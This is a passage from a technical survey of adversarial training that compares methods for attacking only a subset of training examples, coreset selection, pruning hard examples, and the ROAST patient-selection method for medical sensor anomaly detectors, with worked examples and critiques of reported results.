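Dai and colleagues say their method can outperform training from scratch on CIFAR-10. This is true of average accuracy, but the max method has higher union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better.

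The average also hides the continually trained model's weakness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, under which it was only 36.39% accurate, compared with 72.35% under ReColor. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and at 34.92% it was close to that limit. To raise it, the defender would have to improve $\ell_\infty$ robustness, since better resistance to colour shifts would raise only the average.

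Continual training with the max method and no penalty reached a slightly higher union accuracy than the penalised method, 36.02%, and took almost the same total time, 26.75 hours. The penalty was more useful early on, when most of the attacks were still unknown. After the initial $\ell_2$ training, union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.27% with the penalty and 1.24% without it, although the penalty roughly doubled the initial training time.

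### What a defender can infer about an unseen attack

Protection carries over with certainty in one case, when the training set contains everything the new attack can produce. If $A(x)$ is the set of inputs available to the new attacker, then

$$A(x) \subseteq S(x) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \le \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Suppose a glucose model has a certificate for changes of up to 10 mg/dL in each reading. The certificate covers any such change, whether it comes from a drifting sensor, a rounding error or an attacker. It does not cover an attacker who replaces a reading of 70 with 180. If the model had only a robust accuracy score from PGD, its robustness would be uncertain even for changes within the 10 mg/dL limit, because that score is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

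A network that resists two perturbation sets separately may not resist a combination of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and on small rotations and shifts, and its union accuracy was 83.8%. An attack that mixed the two, using a share of each budget, reduced accuracy to 62.6%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes on CIFAR-10 had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

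For attacks outside the training set, a defender has to rely on tests. Generating 100 realistic examples for the malware detector would take about 75 minutes, and that many would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one between 77% and 95%. When no realistic attack is available, the defender can leave a known attack out of training and test on it as a stand-in for the unknown one, but the result depends heavily on which attack is left out. One of Dai and colleagues' models, trained on $\ell_2$ and StAdv attacks, was 70.87% accurate under ReColor and 21.40% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, neither of which was used in its training.

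Testing against more stand-in attacks gives a better estimate of robustness, provided that the defender checks union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under every attack) as well as average accuracy. Dai and colleagues tested models, each trained on a single attack, against twelve kinds of attack. The model with the highest average accuracy, 52.06%, had a union accuracy of 6.28%, so an attacker who could choose among the twelve would succeed on about 94% of images.

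## Perturbing only a fraction of the training data

Ten-step PGD takes ten gradient computations per example, and the training step takes one more. Attacking only some of the examples can avoid much of this work. If a training run attacks a share $a$ of its examples (the perturbed fraction) with $K$ steps each, the average number of gradient computations per example falls from $1 + K$ to $1 + aK$. With ten steps and a quarter of the examples attacked, the average falls from 11 to 3.5. Leaving some examples unaltered may also reduce the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

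There are four ways to do this:

- attack a new random sample of examples at each training step;
- attack one fixed subset throughout training and leave the rest clean;
- score the examples and attack the ones that the score favours;
- attack a selected subset and drop the other examples from training.

Random sampling eventually selects every example. If each pass attacks a random 25% of the data, then over 100 passes each example is attacked about 25 times, and the chance that a given example is never attacked is about 3 in 10 trillion. With a fixed subset, the model never trains on attacked versions of the other examples, so their perturbation budget is effectively always zero. Any robustness on inputs like those must generalize from the attacked subset.

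### The mixed objective

On average, training with random sampling minimises a weighted sum of the clean loss and the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[(1-a)\, L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + a \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)\Big]$$

A model with a single weight shows what $a$ does. Suppose the input $x$ is $-1$ or $1$, the correct output is $y = x$, and the model predicts $wx$. The attacker can shift $x$ by up to 1.5, and the loss is squared error. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the clean loss is $(1-w)^2$. The attack adds $1.5w$ to the error, so the worst-case loss is $(1 - w + 1.5w)^2 = (1 + 0.5w)^2$. Setting the derivative of the mixed objective to zero gives

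$$w = \frac{2 - 3a}{2 - 1.5a}$$

which reaches 0 at $a = 2/3$ and stays there for larger fractions.

| Perturbed fraction $a$ | Best $w$ | Clean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With full adversarial training, the model predicts 0 for every $x$. When only half of the examples are attacked, the prediction still depends partly on $x$, and training removes about two thirds of the avoidable worst-case loss.

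The trade-off exists only because the budget is large enough to change the sign of $x$. With a budget below 1, $w = 1$ minimises both losses, so every fraction gives the same model. Tuning the fraction therefore partly compensates for a perturbation set that is too large.

For a fixed subset $A$ and the remaining examples $B$, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\Big[\, c_A \sum_{i \in A} \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i) + c_B \sum_{i \in B} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\Big]$$

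where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are optional weights, normally 1. In the one-weight model, attacking only the examples with $x = 1$ gives the same $w = 0.4$ as attacking a random half. The examples with $x = -1$ get the same protection without ever being attacked, because both kinds share the weight. A deep network shares some of its parameters across inputs and uses others mainly for particular ones, so only an experiment can show how far protection spreads.

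### Attacking one class and testing the others

In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) perturbed only a subset of the training examples, a method they called subset adversarial training. Their main results use $\ell_2$ balls with a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3.0 on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

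They first attacked a single CIFAR-10 class during training and left the other nine unaltered. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the ten classes, and the average over the nine unattacked classes.

| Class attacked in training | Cars | Trucks | Birds | Cats | Average of unattacked classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 94 | 35 | 9 | 3 | 17.1 |
| Birds | 57 | 56 | 80 | 12 | 34.3 |
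| Cats | 61 | 53 | 28 | 50 | 37.8 |
| All ten | 85 | 81 | 53 | 41 | none |

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero for every class, so attacking only the cat images during training gave the other nine classes more than half of their usual robustness. Similarity between classes did not predict which classes would be protected. For example, attacking bird images protected trucks better than attacking car images did.

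Robust accuracy varied widely around these averages. For example, it was 3% on cats when training attacked only cars. The attacked class often did better than in full adversarial training. Robust accuracy on birds was 80% when training attacked only birds, compared with 53% when it attacked every class. This is plausibly because the network learns to predict "bird" for any image that looks distorted, since only bird images looked distorted during training.

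Protection also spread less at larger budgets. At a radius of 0.25, the average on the unattacked classes ranged from 27.6% to 59.0%, depending on which class was attacked. At a radius of 1.0, it ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%.

The most useful classes to attack were those that an ordinary network finds hard. Losch and colleagues measured difficulty using entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes:

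$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$. The entropy is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class, and 0.69 when it splits it evenly between two. Losch and colleagues averaged each image's entropy over snapshots of an ordinary network taken during training, then averaged over all the images in each class. By this measure, cats and dogs were the hardest classes, and trucks and cars were the easiest.

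In a further test, they added 2,500 rodent pictures from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 as an eleventh class and attacked only those pictures during training. The ten original classes reached 33.3% robust accuracy, although the attacked pictures were less than 5% of the training data.

Losch and colleagues attacked training examples from subsets of several classes. On CIFAR-10, choosing the hardest classes first worked better than choosing classes at random until the subset contained eight of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, random choices worked about as well overall.

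### Attacking a subset of individual examples

Splitting by example worked better than splitting by class. Losch and colleagues ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by entropy and attacked only the hardest. The table shows the results in percent.

| Share attacked | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1 | 91.9 |
| 20% | 59.1 | 91.2 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 66.3 | 89.4 |
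| 80% | 68.7 | 89.4 |
| 100% | 69.0 | 89.2 |

Perturbing the first tenth of the images provided three quarters of the full robustness, and perturbing half came within 3 points of it. Robust accuracy rose similarly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. With half the images perturbed, the gain in clean accuracy was only 0.2 points, so the main benefit at that fraction is less computation.

A defender can give up some of the extra clean accuracy to gain robustness. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight between the two goals. When the subset contained 40% of the images, TRADES raised robust accuracy from 64.9% to 66.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 85.6%. This is a poor tradeoff unless robustness matters much more than clean accuracy.

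The ranking mattered less than these results suggest. Attacking random subsets worked about as well as attacking the hardest images on all three datasets, although attacking the easiest images gave clearly lower robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues suspect that variety among the attacked images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. Replacing entropy with either of two other difficulty scores changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 1.3 points. Choosing a random subset also avoids having to train an ordinary network first, as the entropy ranking requires.

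With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, attacking only the hardest 10% of images left 0% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Losch and colleagues compare this to the collapse seen in one-step training, though it occurred even after they had switched to ten PGD steps of 1/255. It did not occur when they attacked a random 10% or the easiest 10%.

### Weighting the attacked examples

The number of attacked examples and their influence on training are separate choices. With equal weights, attacking 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 gives the worst-case loss a tenth of the total weight. Weighting the attacked examples by $c_A = |B|/|A|$, the ratio of unattacked to attacked examples (9 here), raises that share to one half, and doubling $c_A$ raises it to two thirds.

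Losch and colleagues also tested these weights in transfer learning. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze all but its last layer, and trained a small new classifier on top for CIFAR-10. With 10 attacked classes, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% with equal weights and 30% with balanced weights. Heavier weights on the attacked examples gave the best transfer overall. With these heavier weights, attacking about 30% of the original training images nearly matched full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets.

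The heavier weights reduced both clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 classes that were not attacked during training. They therefore suit a network whose features will be reused for another task, but would be a poor choice for one that has to classify the unattacked classes itself.

### Selection by margin

Ye and colleagues choose a new subset in every batch, based on the current network's margins. Their margin is the network's raw output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. It is close to zero near the decision boundary and negative when the network is wrong. Each example's chance of selection is proportional to

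$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}(x)| + \epsilon_0}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For examples with margins of 0.1, 1 and −5, the chances on a single draw are about 89%, 9% and 2%. The method therefore favours uncertain examples and mostly passes over those that the network gets badly wrong. For the first two passes through the data, when margins mean little, it selects at random.

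Ye and colleagues attacked 25% of each batch and included a control that attacked a random 25%. The attacks used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, was as follows.

| Training method | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| Random 25% | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Small margins, 25% | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| All examples | 78.73 | 38.02 |

Ye and colleagues also tried favouring examples whose gradients point the same way as the batch average. This gave 32.19% robust accuracy, little better than random selection.

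Two results cast doubt on the 10-point gap between margin and random selection. First, the random control had 7 points lower clean accuracy than full adversarial training, whereas in Losch and colleagues' experiments clean accuracy rose when the attacks covered less than half of the data, so this control may have trained badly. Second, the ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, which suggests that the test attack was weak, since ordinary networks normally drop to about 0% at this budget. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack as one of their tests but report only PGD results.

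### Selection by stability

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a network's margin at a point can be unrelated to how quickly its output changes nearby. Suppose a network's output is 10 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and the first output falls by 1,000 per unit of movement in some direction. Despite the margin of 10, moving the input just over 0.01 in that direction changes the predicted class. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not how often training produces one.

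Their score compares the network's raw outputs $f$ for an image $x$ and for an altered copy $\tilde{x}$, made by flipping, shifting or partly erasing the image:

$$s(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}$$

The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. A high score means the outputs changed a lot relative to the size of the alteration, and the method attacks the highest-scoring 20% or 30% of each batch. Asante and colleagues prove that the score is at most the network's steepest rate of change in any neighbourhood containing both images. But a flipped photograph is far outside the ball that the attack searches, so a high score need not mean the network is unstable inside that ball.

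The table gives accuracy in percent under 50-step PGD at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The selective methods attacked 20% of each batch. Tiny-ImageNet contains 100,000 small training images in 200 classes.

| Examples attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| Random | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Small margins | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| Unstable outputs | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

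On CIFAR-10, the margin method no longer had its large advantage over random selection. It beat random selection on CIFAR-100 but did worse than random selection on Tiny-ImageNet. Stability selection beat every alternative on these three datasets, including full adversarial training. On MNIST, stability selection reached 93.52%, compared with 91.82% for random selection and 93.86% for full adversarial training.

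The claim to beat full adversarial training rests on weak baselines. The CIFAR-10 network trained with full adversarial training reached 36.09% robust accuracy, about 10 points below Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, and the network trained without attacks had only 83.46% clean accuracy. Both figures suggest short training, which may favour methods that learn from more clean images. The random control again had lower clean accuracy than full adversarial training. The comparison with random selection is more informative, but an independent group would need to repeat it with longer training and a stronger attack.

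### Screening with random noise

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, look for vulnerable images without computing gradients. They shift each pixel by a random amount of up to 60 levels out of 255, or draw a few random grid lines across the image, and repeat this three times. If the predicted class changes, they add the image to the subset to be attacked. This screening is repeated every four passes and selects 30% to 40% of the training data. Every third training step uses attacked images from the subset, and the other steps use clean images from the whole dataset.

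With FGSM attacks, perturbing only a fraction of the training data lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from 86.10% to 85.46%, but raised it on MNIST from 97.71% to 98.71%. On ImageNet, with another fast training method and a budget of 2/255, top-5 robust accuracy fell from 83.52% to 81.84%.

These results give little evidence about the screening itself, because Gupta and Narayan did not compare it with a random subset on the same schedule. The CIFAR-10 scores are also far above what networks of that period achieved under PGD at 4/255, so the test attack was probably no stronger than the one-step attack used in training. Such a test would hide the weakness of one-step training described earlier.

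### The cost of selection

Based on the number of gradient computations, attacking 25% of the examples with ten-step PGD should save 68% of the work, and attacking 20% should save 73%. The measured savings were smaller because scoring also takes time.

| Selection method | Dataset | Extra work to select | Training time | Time with all examples attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, 25% | CIFAR-10 | One forward pass | 198.5 min | 255.6 min |
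| Margin, 20% | CIFAR-10 | One forward pass | 99.9 min | 18.7 min |
| Stability, 20% | CIFAR-10 | Two forward passes | 16.1 min | 18.7 min |
| Stability, 20% | CIFAR-100 | Two forward passes | 16.0 min | 36.6 min |
| Stability, 20% | Tiny-ImageNet | Two forward passes | 114.0 min | 230.2 min |
| Noise screening | CIFAR-10 | Random changes every fourth pass | 25.1 h | 49.7 h |

The first row comes from Ye and colleagues, who describe the improvement as nearly twofold, although the times show a 22% reduction. When Asante and colleagues ran margin selection themselves, it took more than five times as long as attacking every training example. Computing a margin takes only one forward pass, so the slowdown probably came from their implementation.

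Stability selection reduced running time by 14% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. The method took about 16 minutes on each dataset, and both have 50,000 training images of the same size. The reduction was larger on CIFAR-100 because the baseline took twice as long there, and Asante and colleagues do not explain why. They also give no time for random selection, which should be the fastest of the selective methods because it computes no scores.

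Gupta and Narayan report that their FGSM training took eight to nine times as long as ordinary training. A one-step attack should only double the training time, so perturbing a fraction of the data would save much less time with a more efficient implementation.

### Dropping the unselected examples

A coreset is a small, weighted subset that stands in for a whole dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, choose one whose attacked examples push the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as the full attacked dataset would. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s worst-case loss with respect to the parameters, they look for a subset $C$ and weights $\gamma_j$ that minimise

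$$\Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \sum_{j \in C} \gamma_j\, g_j \Big\|$$

If two examples have almost identical gradients, the coreset can keep one of them and give it a weight of 2. Training then uses only the coreset until the next selection. For convex losses, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that how close training gets to the best achievable loss depends on how well the coreset's gradient matches the full gradient. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works for them.

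Computing the gradients requires attacking every training example, which the method is meant to avoid, so Dolatabadi and colleagues select a new subset only occasionally. If they selected once every 20 passes and kept 30% of the data, the attacks would take as much computation as seven full passes instead of 20. They save more computation by using only last-layer gradients and selecting whole batches. Training starts with some passes over the full dataset.

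They kept 50% of CIFAR-10, 50% of a 100-class ImageNet subset, and 30% of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They report that training ran two to three times faster with slightly lower clean and robust accuracy.

### Removing the hardest examples

A coreset is meant to preserve the influence of the full dataset. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that some of that influence is harmful. They rank images by how often the network misclassifies the clean version during training. In their pruning experiments, they generally train the network on all the images for the first 90 or 100 passes, then remove the hardest ones and continue training.

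The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, under a strong adaptive attack.

| Images removed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70 | 53.36 |

When Lee and colleagues removed a fifth of the images, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.5. Robust accuracy declined when they removed more. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy to 52.56% under the strong attack but reduced it from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD. The benefit also depended on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, removing 10% lowered accuracy under the strong attack from 83.04% to 82.70%.

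Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it trained on them, but 0% when it did not. It resisted many attacks on easy images even without having trained on them. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, so the network had apparently learned little from the correct labels that helped it resist attacks on other images.

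The contrast was even sharper when training used only small subsets. With ordinary training, the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy and the 10,000 easiest gave 78.46%. With adversarial training, the hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and the easiest gave 39.56%.

Because the right number to remove varies with the dataset and the budget, Lee and colleagues prefer to keep every image and soften the labels of the hard ones. An image with difficulty $d_i$, scaled from 0 to 1, gets a target probability of

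$$1 - (1 - \lambda)\, d_i$$

for its correct class, where $\lambda$ is the value for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.13% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy, better on both measures than removing 10% or 20% of the images.

### Whether the results on hard examples conflict

Losch and colleagues found that attacking hard examples is more useful than attacking easy ones, while Lee and colleagues found that training improves without the hard examples. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the experiments compared different things.

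Losch and colleagues kept every image in training and varied only which ones they attacked, whereas Lee and colleagues removed some images entirely. The subsets also differed in size. The hardest half of CIFAR-10 includes many moderately difficult images, which could account for the benefit of hard subsets even if the hardest 10% or 20% do harm. Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since removing more than a fifth of the images made robustness worse.

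The norms and budgets differed too. Attacking the hardest 10% of images worked well in Losch and colleagues' small $\ell_2$ ball, but robust accuracy fell to 0% in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255. In Lee and colleagues' study, which used the same $\ell_\infty$ ball, robust accuracy fell below chance when they trained on hard images alone. So in the setting the two studies share, the hardest images were a bad basis for adversarial training.

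The stopping rules may also matter. Losch and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, memorisation began after the learning rate dropped late in training, and test robustness fell at the same time. Stopping early would avoid some of that harm.

Margin selection is also consistent with the case for removal, because images that a network keeps misclassifying often have large negative margins and are rarely selected for the subset.

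Nobody has yet compared all three treatments of the hardest images (attacking them, leaving them clean and dropping them) using the same network, budget and stopping rule. The closest evidence is the earlier result that setting the budgets of near-boundary images to zero barely changed overall robust accuracy. If the same holds for the hardest images, leaving them clean would be safer than dropping them, because it would avoid much of the 2.5-point loss in clean accuracy.

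Dropping hard records is riskier for a glucose model, which is unlikely to predict rare, dangerous lows if it never trains on them.

### Evidence from other kinds of perturbation

Losch et al., Ye et al., Asante et al., Gupta et al. and Lee et al. all tested image classifiers trained against norm balls. Dolatabadi et al. also worked only with images, but one of their experiments limited changes by a perceptual distance, which compares a trained network's internal representations of two images. Training on coresets of 40% of CIFAR-10 and 50% of a 12-class ImageNet subset at least halved the training time, and accuracy on clean images and under unfamiliar attacks stayed competitive with training on the full datasets.

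Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, studied a sensor attack that no norm ball describes. A self-driving car can work out its position by matching a new LiDAR scan to an earlier one or to a map. The matching software looks for the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that best align pairs of corresponding points $p_i$ and $q_i$:

$$\min_{R,\,t} \; \sum_i w_i\, \| R p_i + t - q_i \|^2$$

The weight $w_i$ reflects confidence in each pair. The attacker runs a copy of the software to find the regions it relies on most, then covers them with material that absorbs near-infrared light, so their points disappear from the scan. The perturbation set contains scans with a few regions missing. Lao and colleagues narrow it by excluding places more than 3 metres above the ground and places in the car's path, where the material would be out of reach or easy to notice. The attack doesn't change the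 car's true position, so the original label is still correct.

Lao and colleagues found that hiding the most important regions reduced accuracy in all three matching models they tested on KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives. It also caused the estimated position to drift in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They propose two defences, adversarial training and anomaly detection.

In this setting, a designer would naturally add a chosen number of attacked scans to the clean ones, but the perturbed fraction also depends on the number of clean scans. Adding 1,000 attacked scans to 1,000 clean ones makes the fraction 50%, while adding them to 20,000 clean ones makes it less than 5%. Repeated attacks on a few stretches of road would also offer less variety than the same number spread over many, which could matter if Losch and colleagues are right about the value of diversity.

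Some selection rules cannot be used directly when a model predicts a number. Entropy needs classes, and a margin needs the error tolerance described earlier. A designer could split the data by patient or machine where Losch and colleagues split by class. Coresets need only gradients, so they carry over unchanged. The stability score can also be computed for a numerical output, but it fails for a linear model with weights $\beta$. If $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$, the score is

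$$s(x) = \frac{|\delta^\top \beta|}{\|\delta\|_2 + \eta}$$

which does not depend on $x$ at all. When the alterations $\delta$ are random and unrelated to the input, ranking examples by this score is the same as choosing them at random.

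## Choosing which patients or machines to train on

Sensor data come in long records, each from one patient, engine or site. OhioT1DM, the dataset behind the glucose attacks described earlier, covers 12 people over eight weeks, with about 12,500 readings per person taken roughly five minutes apart. Models usually take these records as input in overlapping windows. If each window holds 12 readings and starts one reading after the previous window, consecutive windows share 11 readings.

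This makes choosing windows very different from choosing patients. If training attacks a random quarter of these windows, the attacks reach almost every hour of every patient's record. Each window shares readings with 22 others, and the chance that none of those 22 is attacked is $0.75^{22}$, or about 0.2%. Attacking all the windows of three patients also covers a quarter of the data, but it leaves every reading from the other nine unaltered.

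Patients also differ in how easily an attack succeeds. Elnawawy and colleagues report that the same after-meal attack turned up to 97.9% of some patients' normal readings into predictions of high glucose, but only 44.2% of another's.

### How ROAST selects patients

ROAST, a 2026 method for medical sensors, uses these differences to decide whose data to train on. It trains anomaly detectors, which screen readings before they reach the predictor, and does not retrain the predictor itself. An attack that gets past the detector therefore works as well as before. The method has six steps:

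1. Attack the predictor using every patient's record.
2. Score each false reading by its squared distance from the true one, multiplied by a weight.
3. Arrange each patient's scores in time order to form a risk profile.
4. Sort the patients into two clusters with similar profiles, and label the cluster with the lower median score "less vulnerable".
5. Discard the data of the other cluster.
6. Add an equal number of attacked readings from the remaining patients, and train the detector on the mixture.

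A patient's overall score is the average over their $T$ readings, where $x_t$ is the true reading and $x'_t$ the false one:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S\,(x'_t - x_t)^2$$

The weight $S$ comes from a regression that relates the vital sign to the predicted outcome. Each experiment altered only one vital sign, so $S$ was the same for every patient in a dataset and could not affect who was selected. The score measures how far the attack moved the reading, whether or not the prediction changed.

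In their 2025 version of the method, Elnawawy and colleagues instead scored the change in the prediction, squaring it and multiplying by a severity coefficient. The coefficient was 64 if the attack made dangerously low glucose look high and 32 if it made normal glucose look high. Raising a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL scored $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$. They chose the coefficients themselves because they had no access to medical specialists. They tested this version only on the glucose data and with one attack, and trained the detectors without adding attacked readings. Both versions kept the same three of the 12 glucose patients despite the different scores.

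ROAST added two hospital datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Altered reading | Patients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Future glucose | Glucose | 3 of 12 |
| MIMIC | Death in hospital | Pacemaker rate | 889 of 13,000 |
| PhysioNet CinC | Sepsis | Heart rate | 11,299 of 40,336 |

### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of attacked readings that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged readings that were attacked. The main experiments used three detectors. A nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) compares each reading with the most similar training data, a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data, and MAD-GAN uses a generative network to learn how signals change over time. Some further checks added two neural detectors.

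The baseline trained each detector on all patients' normal readings. Three controls added attacked readings and trained on all patients, on only the more vulnerable cluster, or on a random group the same size as the one ROAST kept. These controls separate the effect of choosing patients from the effects of adding attacks and using less data.

Under URET, an attack that does not need the model's internals, ROAST's recall was on average 16.2% higher than the baseline's in relative terms. ROAST also had higher recall than all three controls overall, although with MAD-GAN it only matched training on the full dataset. Much of the average gain over the baseline comes from an 89.8% increase for the one-class SVM on MIMIC. If the average weights the nine combinations of dataset and detector equally, the other eight improved by about 7% on average.

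The MIMIC result is also less impressive than it looks. The false pacemaker rates ranged from 150 to 200 beats per minute, but the highest genuine rate in the dataset was 130. A fixed alarm for any rate above 130 would have caught every one of these attacks without any false alarms on that dataset.

Under FGSM, recall rose by 9.90%, 1.88% and zero for the three detectors, an average of 3.93%, although ROAST's abstract gives 5.89% for attacks that use the model's internals. The kNN detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so false alarms rose from about 40% of all its alarms to 61%. Under PGD, ROAST's average recall was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for detectors trained on all patients with attacked readings added.

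The baseline is weak because four of the five detectors used settings that treat about half of the training data as anomalous. Those settings suit a training set in which half the readings are attacks, but a detector trained only on normal readings would flag about half of the normal readings. For a sensor that reports every five minutes, that means about 144 false alarms a day. The control trained on all patients with attacked readings is therefore a fairer comparison.

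None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of anomaly detectors to training only on normal data, which leaves them vulnerable to anomalies that an attacker has adjusted to look normal. Adding attacked readings to the training data might help, but ROAST adds only readings designed to fool the predictor. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for false readings that fool both.

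Training on fewer patients cut detector training time by 88.3% on average, excluding the time needed to select them. For the glucose data, simulating the attacks took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12. Training the one-class SVM and MAD-GAN once each on fewer patients saved about 29 minutes in total.

### Protection for the excluded patients

In ROAST's evaluation, excluding patients from training did not leave them less protected. Recall for the excluded cluster rose from 0.65 with the baseline to 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 for the cluster whose data ROAST kept. These figures are averages over three datasets, four attacks and five detectors. Elnawawy and colleagues also found similar detection rates for the two groups in 2025.

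Average recall can rise even when one patient loses protection. If recall for eight of the nine excluded glucose patients rose from 0.65 to 0.76 while recall for the ninth fell to 0.31, the average would still be 0.71. The baseline's training data also contained no attacked readings, so some of the improvement may have come from adding them rather than from choosing patients.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, which may be the main harm to excluded patients. Suppose patient A's glucose averages 110 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 15, and patient B's averages 160 with a standard deviation of 40. A simple detector flags any reading more than two standard deviations above the average of its training data. The table assumes normally distributed readings and equal amounts of data from each patient.

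| Training data | Alarm threshold | False reading of 190 | B's genuine readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 213 | Missed | 9% |
| A only | 140 | Caught | 69% |

Leaving B out improves recall for both patients, but most of B's genuine readings now trigger an alarm. If the system discards flagged readings, B may not get insulin when needed.

Similarly, kNN's precision on the glucose data fell by about 5% under URET, which the ROAST paper attributes to false alarms on the normal readings of excluded patients. The other detectors showed no such drop. Reporting precision for each cluster, or preferably for each patient, would show which patients get any extra false alarms.

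### Why ROAST keeps the least vulnerable patients

Most of the selection methods described earlier choose the examples that are easiest to attack, while ROAST discards the patients it rates as most vulnerable. Much of this difference comes from the tasks the models are trained for. A detector learns the range of normal readings, and patients with very variable glucose widen that range until false readings fit inside it. A predictor has to be accurate for those patients too, so it needs their data.

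The choice of patients also affects how useful the added attacks are. *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior* argues that good artificial anomalies are realistic but still distinguishable from normal data. A false reading of 190 meets both conditions for patient A. For patient B, it looks like an ordinary reading, so labelling it an attack would teach the detector to flag genuine readings.

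The glucose data fit this explanation. Two of the three patients ROAST kept had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal (high or low) readings, and one of the excluded patients had the lowest. Detectors trained on the more vulnerable cluster also had lower recall than those trained on the less vulnerable one.

But the task can't be the whole explanation, because results on selecting examples for predictors also differ. Lee and colleagues improved an image classifier's robustness by removing the hardest examples, and Losch and colleagues found that random subsets worked about as well as hard ones. "Vulnerable" also has different meanings. For an image classifier it usually means close to the decision boundary, while ROAST's score measures how much a reading changes.

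A direct test would be to adversarially train the glucose predictor on each cluster in turn and measure its error on both clusters. If the task explains the difference, the predictor should do badly on the more vulnerable patients when training leaves them out, even though the detector does well. Neither version of the method retrained the predictor, so this comparison is still missing.

### Testing on later readings or new people

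How researchers split grouped data determines what a test score means. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained a model to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from the phone sensors of 30 people. When they split the records at random, the error was about 2%, even with two people in the data. When they tested on people the model had not seen, the error fell from 27% with two people in the data to 7% with 30.

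When records are split at random, a model can do well by recognising the person. Saeb and colleagues give the example of two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two people with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that has seen some of each person's records can diagnose the rest perfectly from walking speed without learning anything that would help it diagnose a fifth person.

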